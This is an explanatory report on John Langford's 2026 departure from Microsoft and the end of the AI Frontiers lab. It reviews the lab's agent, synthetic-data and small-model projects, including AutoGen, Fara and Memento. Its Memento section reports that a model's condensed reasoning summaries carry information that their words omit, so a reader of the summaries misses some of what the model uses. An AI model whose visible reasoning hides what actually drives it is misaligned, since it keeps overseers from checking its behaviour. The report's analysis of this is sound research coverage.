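# John Langford's departure from Microsoft and the AI Frontiers research group

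## What happened in November 2026, and who was involved?

On November 6, 2026, the machine-learning researcher John Langford announced on his blog that he had left Microsoft and that AI Frontiers, the research lab he had co-founded there in 2023, was over. The lab had about 50 people. In early September, Microsoft had moved it from Microsoft Research to Microsoft AI, the division that builds the company's own AI models and consumer AI products. In *The End of AI Frontiers*, Langford (2026) attributed his departure to a clash of philosophies, saying that the division's leaders believe in making models bigger and have little interest in research.

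Microsoft's account differs. The company wrote on the lab's web page, which it updated on September 14, that AI Frontiers had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research there, according to EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026). The two accounts are probably compatible because, as EconoTimes pointed out, Langford never specified whether he was declaring the end of the group he had helped to organize or of the broader lab that Microsoft intends to keep. His wording better fits the group. He wishes the people he leaves behind well and regrets that they will have no internships to offer in the coming year, so he clearly thinks that some of the staff still work inside Microsoft AI.

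### The people and the organizations

Langford was a founding member of Microsoft Research New York, according to the speaker biography for Daumé and Langford's *Vowpal Wabbit*, a workshop on open-source machine-learning software. He studied physics and computer science at the California Institute of Technology. According to Microsoft Research's profile of him, he received a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002 and has worked at Yahoo, the Toyota Technological Institute and IBM's Watson Research Center. His earlier research included Captcha, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, and contextual bandits, problems in which a program picks one of several actions and learns only how well that action turned out.

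He is also the main developer of Vowpal Wabbit, an open-source learning system first released publicly in 2007, and he still works on it. In an earlier blog post, Langford described using AI coding agents to prepare its 9.11 release in his spare time, which meant dealing with about 150 open issues. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, lists him as president on its 2021 board. He is therefore well informed, but he also has a personal stake, since some of the research he accuses Microsoft AI of ignoring is his own.

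Langford writes that several colleagues shared his view of what research needed in 2023, and that he organized the lab with them. Dobler (2026) also calls him a co-founder in *Microsofts KI-Labor AI Frontiers endet laut Mitgründer Langford*, a report for the German trade site Dr. Web.

Ece Kamar directed the lab. According to Crowdsourcing Week's *Ece Kamar*, she has a doctorate in computer science from Harvard and sat on the first AI100 panel, which studied how AI will affect the way people live. She rose to deputy director of Microsoft Research's Redmond lab and helped evaluate OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release. Microsoft Research says her research concerns AI systems that work reliably in the open world alongside people. She played a large part in building Microsoft's responsible-AI program, and Microsoft lists her as a technical advisor to Aether, its internal committee on AI, ethics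 and effects in engineering and research. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft's updated September page gives her title as corporate vice president and lab director.

Microsoft Research is much older than the lab. Rick Rashid founded it in 1991, according to AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research*, and its staff publish work on subjects ranging from cryptography to ecology. It presents itself as giving researchers the autonomy to study what they think matters most. Igor Tsyganskiy succeeded Peter Lee as its leader in 2026. Lee became president of Microsoft Science, and by October he was leaving the company.

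Microsoft AI, by contrast, houses Mustafa Suleyman's Superintelligence team, which Microsoft is building up to depend less on OpenAI for its models, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI*. Ali Farhadi was leading the team by August 2026, and he told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that its long-term mission was self-sufficiency. Langford complains about the division's "ex-Inflection leadership", his term for the people who came to Microsoft from Inflection AI, a chatbot startup that Suleyman co-founded.

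### Timeline

The founding date below comes from the lab's own page, which Microsoft Research (2024) first put up in January 2024.

- October 2023: Langford, Kamar's future staff and other researchers start AI Frontiers inside Microsoft Research.
- January 2024: Kamar speaks as the lab's managing director in Microsoft Research's *Panel Discussion* (2024).
- November 2025: Researchers in the lab's New York office release a paper on Next Latent, a new way of training language models.
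- June 2026: The lab releases Fara-1.5, a paper on training AI systems to operate a computer.
- August 2026: The New York researchers release papers on Dion3 and the full-bandwidth transformer, two more new methods.
- August 27, 2026: Foley publishes the interview with Farhadi.
- Early September 2026: Microsoft moves AI Frontiers into Microsoft AI.
- September 14, 2026: Microsoft updates the lab's page to say that the work continues there.
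- October 1, 2026: Stiffler (2026), in *Microsoft executives Peter Lee, president of Microsoft Science, and EVP Ryan Roslansky*, reports that Lee is leaving.
- October 2026: Langford gives a keynote at COLM, a conference on language models, and talks about the lab's code for training small models.
- November 6, 2026: Langford announces that he has left and that AI Frontiers is over.
- November 15, 2026: EconoTimes sets his account beside Microsoft's.
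- November 17, 2026: Microsoft releases new models of its own, as Dotson (2026), in *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models and updates to agentic AI*, reports.
- Late November 2026: The announcement is still the newest entry on Langford's blog.
- November 30, 2026: Microsoft Research, still publishing as before, posts a study of how AI models unlearn.

Langford gives no date for his last day. He writes that he tried and failed to get new methods into use while he was in Microsoft AI, so he must have left between the early-September move and November 6.

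### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function, that predicts the next token of a text. A token is a common word or a piece of a rarer one. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In a post about AI safety, *Curbing AI with Flight Recorders, Brainwash Entrapment Tests, and 3rd Party Evaluation*, Langford stressed that only the pick is random. The probabilities are determined by the preceding text, apart from small rounding differences.

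The function's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine what it computes. A model's size is usually measured by how many parameters it has. In training, the model predicts the next token in text where that token is already known. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its error is −ln p, which is 1.39 when p is 0.25, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and zero when p is 1. A rule called the optimizer then changes every parameter slightly, in a direction that should reduce the error. Pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, repeats this over a very large body of text.

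A common rule of thumb puts the compute for pretraining, meaning the amount of calculation, at six operations per parameter per token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations. For the full-bandwidth transformer paper, which Langford co-authored, the researchers trained models of one billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, EconoTimes reports. Training one standard model of that size on 400 billion tokens would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations (6 × 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹¹). Such a model is small by 2026 standards. Doubling the parameters doubles the training compute and roughly doubles the compute for every token the finished model generates, so a method that gets the same quality from a model half the size would be worth a lot of money.

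Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and updates that list through a stack of layers. Part of each layer lets a token's list draw on the lists of earlier tokens, so the model can connect "it" with a noun several sentences back. Another part transforms each list separately. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state, and the model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute the probabilities for the next token. That hidden state holds much more information than the token the model outputs, because it consists of thousands of numbers and the token is a single entry in a vocabulary. Two of the New York projects, Next Latent and the full-bandwidth transformer, try to make more use of this hidden state.

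Much of the lab's work concerned agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model reads the task and writes an instruction, such as opening a page. Ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. AutoGen, one of the lab's best-known projects, is a framework for coordinating agents, and Fara is an agent that operates a computer. Langford also relies heavily on agents. In a post on his working habits, he counted 16 open terminal panes, 13 of them running coding agents, and estimated that such tools multiplied his programming output by 10 to 100, though he acknowledged that other people saw smaller gains.

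### Scaling a known method and looking for a new one

There are two broad ways to improve a language model. Scaling keeps the method largely the same but uses more parameters, data and compute, while exploratory research looks for a different method without knowing beforehand whether it will work. The New York researchers tried to change three parts of the method. Next Latent changes the training objective, the quantity that training is meant to improve. Dion3 is an optimizer that Langford describes as an improved version of an existing one, Muon. The full-bandwidth transformer is a new architecture, or network design.

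Langford accepts that there is "plenty of evidence that bigger models are better models" in the quality of their predictions, and that a business can forecast the returns to scale far more easily than the returns to research. But he objects to relying on scaling alone. Once a company has settled on the method, he writes, most of the remaining effort goes into getting, making and refining data, which is very different from what his group did.

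He has long had this worry. *Headroom for AI development*, a post on his blog that Dylan Foster and Alex Lamb helped create, describes how speech-recognition researchers spent decades on one family of statistical models, hidden Markov models, before deep learning overtook them. Deep learning also overtook support vector machines, once a leading general-purpose method in machine learning. These examples show that a whole field can stay too long with a method that works, but they were chosen in hindsight from cases where the newcomer won. They don't show how many rival methods failed in the meantime, and that failure rate matters a great deal to a company deciding where to use its compute.

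In practice the two approaches overlap. A better optimizer is a new method, but its main use is to make the next large training run cheaper. A new method also needs a fair amount of scale to be convincing, because its inventors have to show that it beats a strong conventional model. Somebody must first build and train that model, and one researcher can rarely do all of this alone.

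## Why was AI Frontiers set up in 2023, and how did it work?

Langford argued for AI Frontiers on two grounds: researchers needed a strong conventional model to compare against, and they needed to work faster. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he writes, other research groups put so much support and focus behind their work that one person at Microsoft Research, even with a clever idea, was likely to arrive late and convince nobody. He thought research there needed more organization than usual.

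A convincing comparison takes a lot of work. If a researcher invents an optimizer and a small model trained with it makes fewer errors than a standard model (the baseline), the baseline may have been badly tuned. Every optimizer has settings, such as how far each step moves the parameters, and poor settings for the baseline can make almost any new method look good. So the researcher has to tune the baseline as carefully as the new optimizer, then repeat the comparison with larger models, because some gains shrink or vanish as models grow.

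It also takes a lot of compute. A billion-parameter run of 2.4 × 10²¹ operations would take about 70 days on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in practice. With 64 such chips, it would take about 26 hours. Testing one idea at one size, with just three settings each for the old and new methods, means six runs, or most of a week, assuming the code already exists and nothing breaks.

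Rafah Hosn, the lab's group product manager, said on the Microsoft Research podcast *Ideas* that researchers used to be able to build something, try it out for three months and then spend a year turning it into a product. Now, she said, four other innovations would overtake it in the first three months, and researchers who once thought six years ahead were thinking three months ahead. Hosn was promoting the lab and her numbers are rough, but she reached much the same conclusion as Langford from a product management perspective.

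This is a good argument for organizing research, but it's less clear how far it applies. If one person has too little time and compute to test an idea properly, fifty people may also have too little when their competitors have far more of both. The same reasoning could therefore justify moving the lab into a large division like Microsoft AI. Langford grants that joining two AI organizations can concentrate effort, but he objected to the eventual merger over what the larger organization wanted to work on.

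### A lab without a home city

Microsoft Research has labs tied to particular places, such as Redmond and New York, but AI Frontiers was organized around a mission. A short biography of its director, JA Institute's *Dr. Ece Kamar, Managing Director of AI Frontiers, Microsoft Research*, describes the lab as "non-geographical" and "mission-focused". Kamar came from the Redmond lab, while Langford and the others who worked on new training methods were in New York. With fifty people, the group was small for its range of interests, which ran from neural network design to software that uses a web browser.

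By November 2024, Microsoft Research listed Kamar as vice president and lab director. The rest of the founding leadership is harder to identify, because Langford refers to a founding leadership team without naming its other members. Microsoft Research lists Saleema Amershi as a partner research manager in AI Frontiers, and gives the same rank to Ahmed Awadallah, who works on AutoGen and the small language model Phi-4-reasoning. Their seniority makes both of them plausible founders, but it doesn't establish that either was one. Langford says that every other founding leader came to a conclusion like his, but nobody can check this without knowing who they were.

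### Who decided what to work on

Langford says the lab's way of choosing projects was "mostly somewhere in the messy middle" between orders from above and individual choice. Disagreements were sometimes hard to settle, and he doesn't explain who made the final decision. By July 2026, Microsoft Research was describing much the same compromise as a mix of freedom to pursue promising ideas and focused work in teams.

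The lab's papers suggest that both ways of working survived. The June 2026 paper on Fara-1.5 has 15 authors, and Microsoft Research links 14 of them to profiles on its site. An April 2026 paper on locating web agents' errors has four authors, only one of whom has a linked profile. The Fara paper looks like the coordinated effort Langford wanted, while the other looks like the usual small collaboration with outside researchers.

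Hosn described the research as a stack of three layers. The bottom layer covered new architectures and the data for pretraining. The middle layer was fine-tuning, in which researchers train a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples so that it does well in a particular field or at a particular skill. This layer included ways of generating the examples, which mattered most for small models. The top layer was agents, which coordinate several models to carry out complex tasks. The lab hoped agents would eventually learn as they worked. Evaluation and safety were supposed to apply to all three layers.

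The lab depended on product teams elsewhere in Microsoft to put its results into use. Hosn called this co-innovation. The lab looked for teams whose scientists were already asking similar questions, then worked with them on a real problem over several months. She wasn't interested in teams that wanted a feature to release the next day. She expected the lab to benefit too, because putting a system in front of users often raises research questions that nobody in the lab had thought of.

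The weakness of this arrangement is that it depends on a product team wanting the work. Hosn acknowledged that not every team had the ability, time or resources to take part. An agent framework is fairly easy to share, since a product team can try an early version and report what goes wrong. A new architecture is much harder, because the team would have to train a new model from scratch to find out whether it helped. Langford was working on new architectures, and he later complained that his research had no path to real use.

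Short horizons probably made this worse, because three months is enough to improve a tool but may only be enough to find out that the first version of a new architecture doesn't work. Hosn said the lab would make bets that other parts of Microsoft would find hard to make, and that failure was fine as long as people learned from it and moved on quickly. But when asked whether she had ever worked on an outrageous idea, she said she hadn't yet.

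Hosn judged the lab's success first by its culture, by which she meant enthusiasm combined with some skepticism. She then looked at scientific progress, insights that Microsoft and other researchers could use, and practical value to people or businesses. None of these measures is numerical. Langford thought the lab was succeeding, given its size and what its members could do before, but he called this a general impression. He may well be right, but he was a founder, and nobody knows what the same fifty people would have produced separately.

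The lab also had to clear its models before releasing them, even for research. Hosn tried to bring in colleagues responsible for privacy, law and responsible AI at the start of a project, so they could catch a problem before the researchers had built around it. The lab ran evaluations again at the end. Product teams had their own, stricter process for anything they took over.

### From foundation models to agents

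The lab's stated mission changed a good deal in less than two years. In the version online by November 2024, Microsoft Research set out to "expand the pareto frontier of AI capabilities, efficiency, and safety". A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model does better on one of these three qualities without doing worse on another. Expanding the frontier means making new trade-offs possible, for example with a model that is as capable and safe as an existing one but costs half as much to run.

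The lab planned to do this through foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and through platforms for agents that learn. It had three areas of work:

- foundation models themselves
- "next generation platform capabilities", which covered more complex and collaborative forms of learning
- evaluation and understanding, meaning new benchmarks, measurements and experiments to find out what large models can do

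The 2024 text also included a commitment to work on architectures and "learning signals", the information from which a model learns during training. This fairly describes what Langford's New York colleagues went on to do. The mission's wording wasn't entirely settled, since JA Institute gives the third aim as control, while Microsoft Research gives it as safety.

By July 2026, all three research areas were about agents: building agents that run for a long time and adapt as they go, making agents reliable in real conditions, and redesigning work around them. Microsoft Research now wrote that generative AI would fulfill its promise only when people looked at the world through an "agent-native lens", imagining how agents and humans might work together without the constraints of existing processes.

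The mission statement no longer mentioned safety or efficiency. The lab kept some of both aims, since it still wanted agents to be trustworthy and still listed small models and optimization techniques among its achievements. But reliability is a narrower aim than safety, because an agent that always does exactly what its user asks is reliable but may be dangerous if the user asks for something harmful.

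The stated aims also no longer included architectures. Of the nine past projects that Microsoft Research named in July, at least five were agent systems or tools for studying agents. The list included Dion, the predecessor of Dion3, but not Next Latent, although that paper had been out for eight months.

The lab's public description had shifted away from Langford's kind of research about two months before Microsoft moved the lab. This slightly complicates his account, because it suggests that new training methods were already a minority interest among his colleagues. Langford largely concedes this when he writes that much of the lab's work was about making agents work. The web page is limited evidence, though. Agents were part of the mission in 2024 too, and the New York researchers could evidently still do their research, since they released two of their main papers in August 2026, after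 the new text was up. Microsoft updated the page in September to promise both agent and model research, according to EconoTimes.

### Scarce compute and shared code

Langford describes compute as an "often-severe bottleneck" but gives no figures for how much the lab had. A shortage of compute especially limits research on training methods. Testing a change to pretraining requires pretraining both the new models and the baselines, whereas a team building an agent can often start with a finished model and needs compute only to run or fine-tune it.

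The lab kept its work in a monorepo, a single code repository that holds many projects, which let it avoid writing the same code twice. By default, it shared the monorepo with everyone in Microsoft Research. The monorepo included code for pretraining what Langford calls "edge scale" models, which are small enough to run on a device such as a laptop or phone.

A lot of effort goes into such code, though he admits that it may look like a minor detail. It has to turn raw text into tokens, divide the calculation among many chips, save the model regularly so that a crash doesn't lose a week of work, and test the result. A mistake in any of these steps may produce no error message, only a slightly worse model. Code that has already produced a good model therefore gives a researcher a baseline that other people will believe, which Langford thought lone researchers lacked in 2023.

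Langford knew of at least four efforts to build such a model-making pipeline, including the lab's own. The other three teams didn't keep their code where all of Microsoft Research could see it. He doesn't identify them, and they may have had good reasons, such as confidential data or different hardware. Still, Microsoft was apparently paying for much the same work several times over, three years after Langford and his colleagues had decided that its research needed better organization. The duplication is also a reasonable argument for combining the company's AI groups.

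Langford presented the pretraining code to a much larger audience in his October keynote at COLM, in San Francisco. The conference was in its third year, but it sold out at 3,000 people and accepted 856 of 2,939 submitted papers (Klinger, 2026, *Conference Report*). Outside the workshops it ran a single program, with a keynote or a panel at the start of each half-day, so no other talks were scheduled at the same time as the keynotes.

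Langford's slides are titled *Research at AI Speed*, which suggests he was still occupied with the 2023 problem of how researchers can work fast enough for their ideas to matter. In his November post, he describes only one part of the talk, the pretraining code. When he gave the talk, the lab had been in Microsoft AI for about a month and was no longer part of the organization it had built the shared repository for.

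## What did the lab build in AI agents and small language models?

Langford gives the agent framework AutoGen as an example of the lab's work, but Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) had already presented it in *AutoGen* in August 2023, two months before AI Frontiers started. Some of them worked at universities. Several of the Microsoft researchers then joined the lab, where development continued. Much of the lab's later agent work grew out of AutoGen. Magentic-One runs on it, and the lab used a modified Magentic-One to produce the training examples for Fara-7B, a small model that operates a web browser.

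### How AutoGen and Magentic-One coordinate agents

In AutoGen, an agent is a program that receives messages and automatically replies to them. It produces each reply by querying a language model, running code or asking a person. The agents keep exchanging messages until they reach a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of replies. In the simplest arrangement, one agent writes code and another runs it and sends back the output. If the code fails, the first agent gets the error message and tries again.

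Wu and colleagues built a larger example around a coffee company's supply chain. A user asks what would happen if supplier 1 could no longer ship to roastery 2, and three agents deal with the question:

1. The Commander receives the question and passes it to the Writer.
2. The Writer produces code that adds the restriction to the company's planning problem, and returns it.
3. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, which checks whether it is safe to run.
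4. If the Safeguard finds a problem, the Commander sends the code back to the Writer with an explanation. Otherwise it runs the code.
5. The Writer puts the result into words, for example that total costs would rise by 10.5%, and the Commander gives the user this answer.

One agent could do all of this, so Wu and colleagues tested whether a separate Safeguard helped. They used 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe, and measured the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most of the unsafe code and raises few false alarms. The separate Safeguard improved the score by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo but by only 8% with the stronger GPT-4. Dividing the work may therefore have been partly a way to make up for weak models. It also shortened the main program from over 430 lines to 100.

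An AutoGen developer still has to decide how the agents should work together. Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues released in November 2024, comes with a ready-made team. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, directs four others. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them.

The Orchestrator keeps two written records. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses and a plan. Before every step, the Orchestrator answers five questions in the progress ledger: whether the task is finished, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which agent should act next and what that agent should do. A counter goes up whenever the team is looping or stuck. Once it passes two, the Orchestrator considers what went wrong, rewrites the plan and clears the other agents' memories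 before they start again.

One of Fourney and colleagues' sample tasks comes from GAIA, a set of 465 questions for AI assistants. The task is to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The Orchestrator would probably begin by listing the birthplaces and their coordinates as facts to look up, and the two extremes as something to work out. It might also note a guess that the western one is Honolulu, Barack Obama's birthplace. WebSurfer would then find the list, one click or scroll at a time, and Coder would write a short program to compare the longitudes. If ComputerTerminal reported an error because a town had no coordinates, the Orchestrator could send WebSurfer to find them.

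The easternmost place is the birthplace of John Adams and John Quincy Adams, then part of Braintree, Massachusetts, and now in Quincy. GAIA checks answers by matching text, so a team could do all the research correctly and still fail by giving the wrong name.

With two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, Magentic-One answered 38% of GAIA's test questions. GPT-4 alone answered about 7%, the best competing system about 41%, and people 92%. On WebArena, which has 812 tasks on imitation websites, Magentic-One with GPT-4o completed 32.8%, compared with 57.1% for the leading system. Fourney and colleagues used the same team of agents for every benchmark, while some competing systems were specialized for one.

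They also removed parts of the system to measure how much each contributed. Performance fell by 31% when a simple program that only picked the next speaker replaced the Orchestrator. Removing any one of the other capabilities lowered performance by 21% to 39%, so the planning mattered about as much as the tools. The remaining agents sometimes compensated for a missing one. Without the two coding agents, for instance, the system once had FileSurfer read a program and predict its output.

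Fourney and colleagues thought teams of agents were "poised to become the leading paradigm" for this kind of software, but the lab's later work gives some reason for doubt. In 2026 its researchers replaced a descendant of Magentic-One with a single agent running on GPT-5.4, and success on one set of web tasks rose from 67% to 83%. The new agent also had a newer model, so the comparison doesn't show that one agent is better than several. It is consistent with the AutoGen result, though, in which the stronger model gained less from dividing the work among agents.

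Magentic-UI followed in 2025 and gave people more control over a team of AI agents. A user could edit the plan before the agents started, take over the browser and approve risky actions.

### AgentInstruct and the lab's share of Phi

The lab also used teams of agents to write training data. Fine-tuning a model takes many examples of requests with good answers, which people are slow to write. A common shortcut is to have a strong model answer a fixed list of requests, but the examples tend to be too similar. *AgentInstruct* (Mitra, Del Corro and colleagues, July 2024) describes a method that also generates the requests, starting from ordinary documents.

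One example starts with a web article about uric acid. An agent rewrites it as a passage arguing that high uric acid may raise the risk of heart disease. Other agents write questions about the passage, drawing on a list of 43 question types. One question is which new fact would most strengthen the argument. Another agent then suggests ways to make the question harder, such as adding an answer that looks relevant but isn't, and an editor agent makes the change. Because each document leads to different passages and questions, the examples vary much more than they would if the agents reworded a fixed set.

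Mitra and colleagues built such sequences for 17 skills and produced about 25 million pairs of requests and answers. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on these pairs and compared the result, Orca-3, with Mistral's own fine-tuned version. Orca-3 scored 54% higher on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and 19% higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is good evidence that the data was better than Mistral's, but weaker evidence that small models can improve without help from large ones, because powerful models such as GPT-4 wrote the examples.

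The lab's page also lists Phi, Microsoft's family of small language models, but the lab made only some of them. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 appeared in June and September 2023, before the lab existed. The Phi entry links to the December 2024 announcement of Phi-4, which several lab members co-authored, including Jyoti Aneja, Harkirat Behl and Piero Kauffmann. Awadallah, also from the lab, worked on Phi-4-reasoning, a 2025 version with 14 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning.

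Phi-4-mini seems to have come from elsewhere in Microsoft. Its technical report names more than 70 authors, hardly any of whom appear on the lab's list of people. Phi-2 and Phi-3 are harder to attribute. Microsoft Research associates Sébastien Bubeck, who led the early Phi work, with the lab, so part of the original team probably belonged to it for a while. The lab can fairly claim a large part in Phi-4, but not the success of the whole Phi family.

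### How Fara operates a computer

Awadallah, Lara and colleagues released Fara-7B in November 2025 (*Fara-7B*, 2025). The model combines the lab's work on agents, synthetic data and small models, but it doesn't use Phi. The lab fine-tuned it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba that can process images.

At each step, Fara-7B receives the user's request, the three most recent screenshots, the page's address and a record of its earlier thoughts and actions. It writes a short note about what is on the screen and what to do next, followed by one action, such as a click at specific coordinates. Many other web agents rely on a page's accessibility tree, a description of its buttons and fields meant mainly for screen readers. Web designers often neglect it, so Awadallah and colleagues trained Fara-7B to work without it.

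The internet has plenty of text but very few recordings of people using a computer step by step. The lab therefore had to generate its own examples:

1. A language model invents tasks for real websites. For about two-thirds of the tasks, an agent explored a randomly chosen site and adjusted the task as it learned what the site could do. Most of the rest came from pages that the researchers had picked for particular skills, such as booking a restaurant.
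2. A modified Magentic-One attempts each task. It stops at a "critical point", meaning just before it would make a purchase, send a message or use personal information without permission.
3. Three language-model judges check the attempt. One compares the result with the request, another scores it against a list of criteria and requires at least 80% of the points, and the last looks for claims that the screenshots don't support.

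Many attempts never reached the judges. For flight bookings, 84% ended in an error and only 3% passed, although a commercial service that manages browser sessions raised the pass rate to 11%. The final collection held 145,603 successful attempts with about a million steps. Awadallah and colleagues put the cost at roughly $1 each, based on the average for 600 attempts. Usable examples of flight bookings probably cost much more, because most of the attempts failed. The judges agreed with people 83.3% of the time and passed 16.7% of the attempts that people considered failures, so the model learned from some bad examples.

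Fara-7B completed 73.5% of the tasks on WebVoyager, a benchmark on live websites. OpenAI's computer-use-preview, a much larger model, completed 70.9% in the lab's tests. Fara-7B cost about 2.5 cents a task, against 91 cents for OpenAI's model. On Online-Mind2Web, a harder benchmark of 300 tasks, OpenAI's model completed 42.9% and Fara-7B 34.1%. A web agent built on GPT-5 scored much higher than both, with 90.6% on WebVoyager and 57.7% on Online-Mind2Web.

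A language model judged the attempts for the WebVoyager scores. When the company Browserbase had people check Fara-7B's attempts instead, it found a success rate of 62%. The other models' scores also fell under human checking, so Fara-7B may keep its rank, but its WebVoyager score overstates how many tasks it finished.

### What changed in Fara-1.5

The first Fara could learn only from tasks that an agent could safely try on public websites, so its training left out what happens after someone logs in or presses the final button. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) addressed this gap in the next version, *Fara-1.5*, by building six imitation websites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace. For each one, people recorded themselves using a real site of that kind, a coding agent built a working copy, and the researchers corrected the copy over three to five rounds.

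On an imitation site, the agent can send an email or book a room without affecting anyone. The researchers also control the database behind the site, so they can compare it before and after an attempt. If the task was to move a meeting to Tuesday, only that meeting's record should have changed. The researchers still use a language model to judge whether the change matches the request, but the database changes are much better evidence than a screenshot.

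The lab also changed the judging. One new judge checks for wasted clicks and repeated actions, and the lab kept only attempts that scored at least 4 out of 5 for efficiency. Another checks whether the agent asked the user when it should have. The original Fara stopped at critical points, while the new models ask for permission and continue if they get it. The lab trained versions with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, starting from Alibaba's newer Qwen3.5 models.

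The table gives success rates in percent. The last column is for WebTailBench v1.5, the lab's own benchmark of less common web tasks, and counts an attempt as a success only if it ended in the right result.

| System | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B (November 2025) | 73.5 | 34.1 | 24.1 |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion (June 2026) | 80.8 | 57.3 | 27.4 |
| Fara-1.5, 9 billion (June 2026) | 86.6 | 63.4 | 32.3 |
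| Fara-1.5, 27 billion (June 2026) | 89.3 | 72.3 | 40.2 |
| OpenAI Operator (2025) | 87.0 | 58.3 | – |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Computer Use (2025) | – | 57.3 | – |
| GPT-5 web agent (2025) | 90.6 | 57.7 | 45.1 |
| GPT-5.4 agent that made the training examples (2026) | 93.4 | 83.4 | 57.4 |

These are impressive results for small models. The 9-billion-parameter version nearly doubled Fara-7B's score on Online-Mind2Web, and even the smallest one roughly matched the large 2025 systems there. But the GPT-5.4 agent was ahead on every benchmark. Fara-1.5 learned by imitating that agent, so Awadallah and colleagues treat its scores as an approximate ceiling for this kind of training. On WebTailBench, the largest Fara failed to get the right result on about 60% of the tasks.

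It's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the imitation websites, because the starting model and the agent that made the examples also got better. In one experiment that bears on this, the lab copied four real websites, trained a model on the copies and tested it on the originals. Its success rate was 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for a model trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. Practice on copies evidently carries over to real sites, although having more training data may account for part of the gain.

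All three new models refused all 111 harmful tasks in a benchmark the lab had published with Fara-7B. However, the lab had created some of the training examples by writing variations on those same tasks, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the models would respond to unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests.

Fara also took a lot of compute. Training the 9-billion-parameter version took about four days on 32 Nvidia B200 chips, or about 128 chip-days, and the largest version took about 320 chip-days. The billion-parameter pretraining run described earlier would take about 70 chip-days on the older and slower H100. Compute was often scarce, so agent projects like Fara probably competed for it with the New York researchers' experiments on training methods.

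### Memento, a model that condenses its own reasoning

*MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the New York work, and Langford is one of its ten authors. Models that reason before answering may write tens of thousands of tokens. To avoid repeating calculations, the software stores some of the numbers the model computed for each earlier token in a KV cache, which grows with every token and takes up a lot of a chip's memory. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues trained models to write their reasoning in blocks and end each block with a short summary, called a memento. The software then deletes the block's stored numbers but keeps the summary's, and the model continues from there.

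They made the training examples from 228,000 existing pieces of model-written reasoning. They first asked a strong language model to divide each piece into sensible blocks, which didn't work well, because there were too many possible divisions to consider together. So they had the model rate each gap between sentences from 0, for the middle of a calculation, to 3, for a major change of direction. An ordinary algorithm then chose the division into K blocks that maximized

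(sum of the ratings at the chosen gaps) / K − 0.5 × σ/μ

where μ is the average length of the blocks and σ is the standard deviation of their lengths. The first part of the formula favors natural breaks, and the second penalizes blocks of very uneven length. Every block also had to contain at least 200 tokens.

Another model call summarized the blocks, and a judge scored each summary out of 10. Only 28% of the first drafts reached the required 8. The rest failed mostly because they left out formulas or values that later steps needed. After two rounds of feedback, 92% passed. An average block of about 1,150 tokens became a summary of about 194.

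Training had two stages. The model first learned the format with all its text visible, then practiced with the finished blocks hidden. In a plain-language article about Memento, the researchers report that about 30,000 examples are enough to teach a model to work this way.

The method cut the peak size of the KV cache by about half or slightly more, and let the same hardware produce about 1.75 times as much text. Accuracy fell moderately. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, went from 75.2% to 72.6% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The average loss over five groups of tests was 3.5 percentage points for that model and 6.3 for one with 8 billion parameters. Kontonis and colleagues found that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, could close the gap. The paper appeared at COLM 2026, the conference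 where Langford gave his keynote.

Their most surprising finding is that the model still relies on information from a block after the software deletes it. The model computes the summary's stored numbers while it can still draw on the full block, so those numbers may contain information that the summary's words leave out. When the researchers recomputed the numbers from the summaries without the blocks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 15 percentage points.

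Kontonis and colleagues see readable summaries as an advantage over methods that compress reasoning into numbers alone. Readability is an advantage, but a person who reads only the summaries will miss some of what the model uses. The finding also supports the New York group's interest in hidden states.

### How much of it reached Microsoft's products

AutoGen had the clearest route into use. In October 2025, Microsoft introduced Microsoft Agent Framework, which combines ideas from AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, an existing Microsoft toolkit for building AI applications. The framework also includes a way of coordinating agents modeled on Magentic-One. Microsoft supports it for business customers and presented it as the successor to both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel. As a result, new development moved away from the AutoGen project.

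Microsoft offered Phi-4, Fara-7B and a version of Fara-1.5 through Foundry, its cloud service for developers. This made them available to paying customers, but listing a model in a catalog is a much smaller commitment than building it into Windows or Office. Awadallah and colleagues still described Fara-1.5 as a research preview in June 2026. They thanked six members of the team behind Edge, Microsoft's web browser, for close collaboration. That looks like the kind of partnership Hosn wanted, but it doesn't show that Edge ever used the model.

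The lab shared its other projects mostly as open research. It released the code for Magentic-One, and Kontonis and colleagues published Memento's code and training data. AgentInstruct may have been most useful inside the lab, since Fara's system for generating tasks used AgentInstruct's method of refining them in several steps.

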